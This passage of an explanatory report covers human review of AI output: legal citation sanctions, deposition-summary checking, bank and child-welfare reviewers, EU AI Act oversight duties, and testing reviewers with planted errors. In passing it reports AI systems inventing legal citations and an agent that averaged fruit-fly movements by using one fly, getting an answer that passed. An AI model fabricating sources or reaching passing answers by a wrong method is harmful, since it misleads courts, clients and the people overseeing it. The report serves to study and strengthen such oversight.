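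Penalties like these make a missed error worse for the reviewer, but they can't give the reviewer more time. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by citing legal authorities that AI had invented. One was local counsel, a lawyer who handles a case in a particular court alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He took responsibility but said he had received the filing at the last minute. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. The judge seems to have taken the lack of time into account, though lawyers can't count on that.

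In law, unlike in the invented clinic, opposing lawyers are paid to read the filing critically, and they gain if they find a false citation. This safeguard is weaker when the other side has no lawyer, and it comes too late for a client whose lawyer relied on a false citation when deciding whether to sue.

### Facts linked to a transcript

Citations are short and easy to look up, but much legal work involves summarising long records. The transcript of a deposition, which is testimony a witness gives under oath before trial, can run to hundreds of pages. A lawyer who reads an AI summary of it needs to know whether the summary is accurate and what it leaves out.

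Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, describe a prototype for this task. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts key facts from the transcript as separate sentences, which the researchers call nuggets. Each comes with the page and line numbers of the supporting testimony.
2. A model compares the summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing.
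3. It also judges whether the citations in the summary are accurate and whether they support the whole claim.
4. The lawyer sees the results beside the summary and the transcript, clicks through to the testimony and decides what to change.

In the researchers' example, a summary says a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony gives the amount but doesn't mention life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as accurate but insufficient. A tired reader could easily miss the omission because the number matches.

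The prototype can also place two summaries side by side. It highlights facts that appear in both, those in only one, and those from the transcript that neither includes. The list of missing facts could be its most useful feature, because reviewers find omissions hard to spot in any draft.

Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines each. They did not test it with lawyers, and they report no figures for its accuracy or any time saved. Their work is therefore a design proposal and does not show that the prototype helps lawyers catch more errors. Nextpoint, a company that employs one of the researchers, supported the project with a gift.

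One weakness of the design is that the AI both writes the list of facts and judges the summary against it. If the model overlooks a witness's admission when it builds the list, the screen won't report the admission as missing, and the lawyer may take that as reassurance. A trial should test for this by having some lawyers read transcripts in full and comparing what they find with what other lawyers find using the prototype.

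Farzi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. This could be good or bad, because the experts may have found the evidence faster, or they may have trusted the summary more and changed less of it.

### Bored reviewers in banks

Banks worry that a loan officer who checks AI-prepared documents may find nothing wrong for weeks and then miss a costly error. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business, who warns that the brain of someone who checks every day and finds nothing "will tune out". The low-prevalence effect supports this concern, although Hall's example of a one-in-a-million error is far rarer than anything tested in the experiments on that effect.

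In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, 230 US bank professionals named the human factor that posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements.

| Greatest risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | 34% |
| Misaligned incentives | 27% |
| Skills gap | 21% |
| Shadow AI | 17% |

These are opinions, not measurements of missed errors. The first two answers may also overlap. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer points out that people whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI. They would look biased to an observer, even if they were responding sensibly to how the bank pays them.

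Hall says that every bank currently has a person in the loop, but he expects pressure to remove them because running both agents and people costs more than running agents alone. He also warns that banks may not report how long checking takes. In his hypothetical example, an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them, but the bank mentions only the three minutes.

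The consultant Leigh Coney suggests several ways to keep reviewers alert:

- Rotate reviews among teams.
- Appoint a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for errors that others have accepted.
- Bring in outside specialists from time to time, since they are less used to the system.
- Audit approved outputs, and plant errors to see whether reviewers notice them.
- Record how confident reviewers are before and after a check, and compare this with how often they are right.

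The last suggestion would produce a record that a bank could use. A team with high confidence and low accuracy needs attention, but confidence scores alone would reveal little, as in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The article reports no results from a bank for any of these ideas. It also doesn't say how many cases each reviewer handles or how long a review takes, and it mentions no equivalent of the daily slide limit for US cytology staff. A signature shows only that someone approved the file, so a bank that wants to document its reviews properly should also record caseloads and review times.

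### Caseworkers and risk scores

Public agencies use similar software to make decisions about people who can't go elsewhere. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. It recommends investigating the reports with the highest scores, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

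De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied decisions by county staff whose software displayed some wrong scores because of a technical fault. Staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the software, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

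The likely reason is that staff had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so they could notice a score that didn't fit. They were in much the same position as a nurse who has read the medication list before seeing the draft. The study is especially valuable because it followed real decisions that had consequences, and the staff didn't know that researchers would later examine their response to faulty scores.

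In this study, however, a "wrong" score meant one that differed from what the software should have calculated. The results therefore don't show that staff could recognise a mistake the software makes when it works as designed, such as consistently overrating the risk for families with long histories of contact with public services. They also don't show that each decision to override was right for the child.

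Officials can also use AI in ways that make a later check almost meaningless. Bot Mutiny describes an English police officer who uploaded a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the statement most likely to produce a high sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A supervisor could have checked the statement's facts against the transcript, but only the mother could say whether it expressed what she felt.

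Agencies also have to justify how they reached a decision. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a biology lab that asked an AI agent to average the movements of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly to represent all of them, and its answer happened to be close enough to pass. A benefits agency could have the same problem. If software reaches the right payment by a wrong method, a caseworker who checks only the amount will approve it. The agency then can't defend the decision on appeal, and the next claimant may get the wrong amount.

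### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps decide who receives public benefits. It divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

Article 14 covers design. Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

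- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The article sets a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

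Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months in most cases. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law, and keep the logs with the records those rules already require.

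Organisations don't yet have to comply with either article. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting dates, so guides that give August 2026 are out of date.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
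| Systems in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

The same regulation softened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. Enforcement of the literacy rules began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

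Neither article limits how many cases a reviewer may handle or sets a minimum detection rate. Article 26 doesn't define its four requirements, so an organisation has to decide what they mean for a particular job. The invented clinic's drafting system might or might not count as high-risk, depending on its intended purpose, but the requirements are a useful test either way.

| Requirement | What the clinic could show |
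|---|---|
| Competence | The nurse could have written the replies herself |
| Training | She has seen examples of the errors this system makes |
| Authority | She can discard a draft or hold back a reply without asking a manager |
| Support | She has the patient's record, a doctor to ask and enough time |

The clinic fails the last requirement if it expects the reviewer to check all 100 drafts fully on the plain screen, because the checks don't fit into her shift. Many real organisations may have done less than the clinic. An article by the privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. The paper *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations.

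The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias is harder to assess. Someone can know about the bias and still accept a wrong draft because reaching the evidence means clicking through three windows. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can improve the interface, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer gets and whether to tolerate slow checks.

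### Responsibility without the means to act

The strongest critics doubt that better wording would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies help to justify faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the person overseeing the software instead of dealing with its flaws.

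Data & Society makes a related criticism of AI agents, saying that companies find it easier to add an approval prompt than to tell users clearly what the agent has done. In one study it cites, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A user who approved the answer without reading the log would be in what researchers call a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they were in no position to prevent.

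The AI Act partly addresses this criticism by placing its duties on providers and deployers. Dennstädt and colleagues report fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk rules, and individual reviewers don't pay these fines. Their employers can still discipline them, though, and professional rules can be harsher. In the case Brinsa describes, the court penalized the lawyer but not his firm.

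Defenders of human review can reply that the evidence supports improving reviewers' working conditions, not removing reviewers. The hotline staff in Allegheny County recognised some faulty scores when they had independent evidence and could override the software. Data & Society itself says that AI agents will always need human oversight because they will never stop failing completely. It recommends giving oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and subject knowledge to intervene, and giving organisations access to records when something goes wrong. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, similarly argue that oversight in medicine requires competence and independence, not just a person's presence.

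A named reviewer also gives the affected person someone to appeal to. A second AI can flag a doubtful benefits decision, but a claimant needs an official who can hear new facts, reverse the decision and explain why.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the reviewed drafts are compared with. If the clinic will use the drafting system anyway, a nurse who catches three of five dangerous drafts is clearly better than no nurse. But the clinic may have adopted the system only because it could promise that a nurse would check everything, in which case the fair comparison is with replies nurses write unaided. Suppose five in every 100 drafts are dangerous and the nurse catches three. Two dangerous replies would still reach patients, twice as many as if nurses writing unaided made one dangerous mistake per 100 replies.

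Under Green's alternative, before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The agency could still name a reviewer, but it would have to show that the reviewer can do the job before making that person responsible for it.

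## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

Green argues that agencies should show that human oversight works before they rely on it. The approval rate, the share of outputs that reviewers accept, is the most readily available measure, but it is weak evidence that they catch errors. If an AI system gets 30 of 1,000 drafts wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 drafts at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the 30 wrong ones. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is consistent with either kind of reviewing.

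In general,

approval rate = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f],

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate. Many combinations of d and f produce the same approval rate.

An approval rate can still reveal the worst reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often reviewers override a machine with the machine's measured error rate, and notes that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing. If 5% of the clinic's drafts are dangerous and the nurse sends 99% unchanged, she catches at most one in five of the dangerous drafts.

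### A test in six steps

A clinic that already has a reviewer could test the review step as follows:

1. List the errors that review should catch, and decide how many may get through.
2. Search the logs for approvals that came too fast to be full checks.
3. Have a second person check a random sample without seeing the nurse's decisions, to learn how often the AI is wrong and in what ways.
4. Plant errors of those types in the nurse's queue throughout the shift, along with drafts that a clinician has confirmed are correct.
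5. Calculate both rates with their margins of error, and estimate how many real errors get through.
6. Change whatever seems to cause the misses, then test again.

### Second readers and first judgements

The main advantage of a blind second review is that it tests reviewers on real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated work and record whether each defect was found during review, after review or once the work was in use. The clinic could likewise record whether the nurse, a second reader or a patient found each error.

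The second reader misses errors too, so the clinic can only estimate the nurse's detection rate:

detection rate ≈ errors both readers found ÷ errors the second reader found.

If the second reader finds 32 errors and the nurse had caught 24 of them, the estimate of the nurse's catch rate is 75%. This assumes that the errors the second reader finds are typical of all the errors. If 50 drafts are wrong, and both readers catch the 30 obvious errors but miss the 20 omissions, the estimate is 100%, although the nurse caught only 60%. A second review is also slow. At an error rate of 5%, the second reader has to check about 600 drafts to see 30 errors, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each.

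Recording the reviewer's judgement before and after the AI's answer appears can show whether the AI helps. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend counting decisions that change from correct to incorrect as well as those that improve. They describe an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The operators' biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. The AI may have changed few decisions, or it may have led operators to correct many errors and introduce slightly more. Comparing each operator's two answers would show which happened.

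This measure can mislead because people may change their minds on a second look even without AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos, then saw an AI's ratings and could revise their own. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale, but the study had no comparison group that rated the videos twice without AI. The person who set the reference ratings had also read the AI's comments, and the improvement was smaller against reference ratings made without those comments. Asking reviewers for a first judgement also changes how they review, so the results may not apply to a screen that doesn't ask for one.

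### Time and overrides during a shift

Time per item is most useful for spotting very quick checks. If the nurse approves a draft about medicines after 20 seconds, she almost certainly hasn't compared it with the record. Long times are weaker evidence of careful checking, because they can include interruptions or, as in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, time spent on repairs.

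A fall in overrides during a shift is even harder to interpret. The mammogram readers studied by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recalled fewer women as a session went on, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The nurse might override less because she is tired, has stopped making needless changes or is seeing better drafts. Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment gave clearer evidence because every tester saw one planted dangerous command. The clinic could plant equally difficult errors early and late in the shift.

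### Planted images in baggage screening

Airports have the most developed system for planting errors. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it added the image. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

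Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. When the average score was below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

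The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises with a longer test:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁],

where r₁ is the current reliability and r₂ the reliability of a test k times as long. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 takes 3.9 times as many images, or nearly 400.

The researchers also compared screeners' scores on planted images with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those with higher scores did better, which supports using the scores to compare screeners. But the average score was higher than 79%, so a screener who scores 90% on planted images will probably miss more than 10% of real threats.

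The system has side effects. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to look for flaws may miss real threats that have none. They may also recognise images they have seen before, which could partly explain why average scores rose over the four years. When the system reports that it planted nothing, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

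Planting threats also makes them more common, which counteracts the low-prevalence effect. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) reports that target frequency changed how readily screeners reported a threat. Airports want this effect, but it means that the score measures how well screeners detect threats while images are being planted. If a clinic planted errors for a month and then stopped, its nurse might catch fewer real errors afterwards.

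The method is much slower with text than with X-ray images. Screeners take about three to five seconds per image when checkpoints are busy, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. If 2.9% of bags contain a planted image, as at the airport in the 2025 study, a screener sees 100 planted images in three to five hours of viewing. At two planted errors a day, the nurse would need 50 working days to see 100.

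### Planting errors in AI output

A planted error has to be a real error. In *EduPanel*, the researchers altered 34 of the AI's ratings to test the experts, but had to exclude eight of the altered ratings because experts disagreed about the right rating or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The clinic should have a second clinician confirm each planted error before the nurse sees it.

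The mix of planted errors also affects the measured detection rate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People also find omissions hard to notice, so a clinic that plants only wrong doses and dates will probably overestimate its nurse's detection rate.

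If software chooses which drafts the nurse reviews, the clinic should plant the errors before that step, so that the test covers both the software and the nurse. If the software flags 80% of dangerous drafts and the nurse catches 78% of those, the whole process catches only 62%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI developers run a similar test and count the planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. It reports that no developer has run or published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

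### From a score to the errors that remain

Suppose the clinic plants 30 errors over three weeks and the nurse catches 24, or 80%. Wilson's formula gives a margin of error that works for small samples:

[x + z²/2n ± z × √(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where x is the share caught, n the number planted and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. With 80 caught out of 100, it would run from 71% to 87%.

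The table shows what these rates mean for 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong. The 14% is roughly the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment.

| Detection rate | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 5 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 63% | about 31 | about 19 |
| 14% | 7 | 43 |

The estimate of ten also assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose the nurse caught 18 of 20 planted conflicts with the record (90%) and six of ten planted omissions (60%). If half of the real errors are omissions, she can be expected to catch 75% of the real errors, and 12 or 13 wrong drafts get through. The clinic also needs to check how often she rejects correct drafts, since a nurse who rejected every draft would catch all 30 planted errors.

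### What to do with the result

The clinic needs a standard to compare the score with. If nurses writing unaided make ten dangerous mistakes per 1,000 replies, the clinic might allow the same rate with AI. If 50 of every 1,000 AI drafts are wrong, the nurse then needs to catch at least 40 of them, a detection rate of 80%.

| Planted errors caught (of 30) | What the clinic can conclude | Response |
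|---|---|---|
| 29 or 30 | The whole interval is above 80% | Keep the review step and retest from time to time |
| 20 to 28 | The interval includes 80% | Keep testing, and have a second person check the riskiest drafts |
| 19 or fewer | The whole interval is below 80% | Change the review step now |

The errors she missed can suggest what to change:

- **Change the screen** if she catches errors in the text but misses conflicts with the record. The medicines and allergies should appear beside every draft.
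- **Cut the load** if she does well early in the shift or on quiet days and badly at other times. CASRA (2023), a Swiss security research centre, reports that baggage screeners could probably work for 30 to 40 minutes at a time, instead of the 20 that European rules allow, if they can stop early. The clinic would have to find its own limit for text.
- **Change the reviewer** if she misses errors with the evidence in front of her and enough time to read it. The new reviewer should be able to write the reply unaided.
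- **Stop relying on review** if these changes don't raise the detection rate enough. Nurses could write replies about medicines by hand and use AI only where mistakes are minor. Software could also compare each recommended medicine with the patient's list, but the clinic should test it with planted errors too.

Thirty errors are too few to establish a pattern, so the clinic should treat any apparent pattern as a clue and test again after each change. But some results are bad enough to act on immediately. If the nurse catches only four of the 30, the confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 5% to 30%, and her full check may be no better than a skim. The clinic should then stop sending AI-drafted medical advice until it knows why she missed so many errors.

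### Proposed measures for people who oversee AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi list ways to measure whether people still oversee AI agents properly. They present two of these as new.

| Proposed measure | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or don't get longer for complex work | Partly. Dissanayake and colleagues compared time on caught and missed defects, but didn't use it as an alarm |
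| Reviewers override less as they tire | Partly. Ancker and colleagues studied responses to clinical reminders, not AI agents |
| Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise | No, a new proposal |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | Yes, at airports and in experiments with AI output |
| The agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires | No, a new proposal |
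| A later audit finds mistakes in past decisions | Yes, for example when US laboratories rescreen cell samples |
| Reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's | Yes, by Buçinca and colleagues and in *EduPanel* |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Airports already retrain screeners with low scores. A single miss is a poor trigger, though, because a nurse who catches 80% of planted errors and sees two a day will miss one every two or three days. The clinic should wait for a run of misses that would be unlikely at her normal rate.

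### The cost to staff and the risk to records

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A nurse who knows her manager tracks review times can leave each draft open for five minutes without reading it.

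Regular tests can cause "some on-the-job paranoia" among airport security staff, according to a book on US airport security quoted by Inside Higher Ed. Bassetti (2017), in *Airport security contradictions*, studied an Italian airport and found that a change to its planted-image system had unforeseen effects that could increase workers' resistance. The clinic should tell nurses that it plants errors and why, without revealing which drafts contain them. It should use early results to fix the review step, not to rank or punish individuals, because 30 planted errors are far too few to judge anyone's performance.

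Thirty planted drafts add 150 minutes of checking. If writing and confirming each one takes another 15 minutes, the test uses ten staff hours in total. Fully checking 100 drafts on the plain screen already takes longer than a shift, so the clinic will need to remove other work during the test. Otherwise the nurse will rush, which will lower the detection rate being measured.

The clinic can plant an error in a real patient's draft or create a fictitious patient with a complete record. Altering a real draft is more dangerous, because a software fault could send the altered version. A fictitious patient avoids that risk, and the clinic can inspect the whole case beforehand, but staff may notice that they don't know the patient's name.

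A forensic laboratory has shown that fictitious cases can work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team in Houston submitted 973 test cases between 2015 and 2018, with invented names, addresses and offence details. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. The team also kept test data out of wider databases. For example, its fingerprint tests used only property and other non-violent crimes, because the laboratory searched those prints only in a local database.

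The clinic would need similar protections:

- The software blocks every message, prescription and bill for a fictitious patient, whatever the nurse clicks.
- Nobody plants an error in a real patient's record, since another clinician could act on it before anyone removes it.
- If the clinic alters a real draft, the software withholds that version even if the nurse approves it, then returns the original to her for a normal check.
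- Nurses get their results at the end of the shift. Immediate feedback on planted errors could lead them to treat silence as proof that a draft is safe.
- Someone outside the review team keeps a list of planted errors and confirms each day that every one is out of the queue. If one is missing, the clinic stops sending AI-drafted replies until staff find it.
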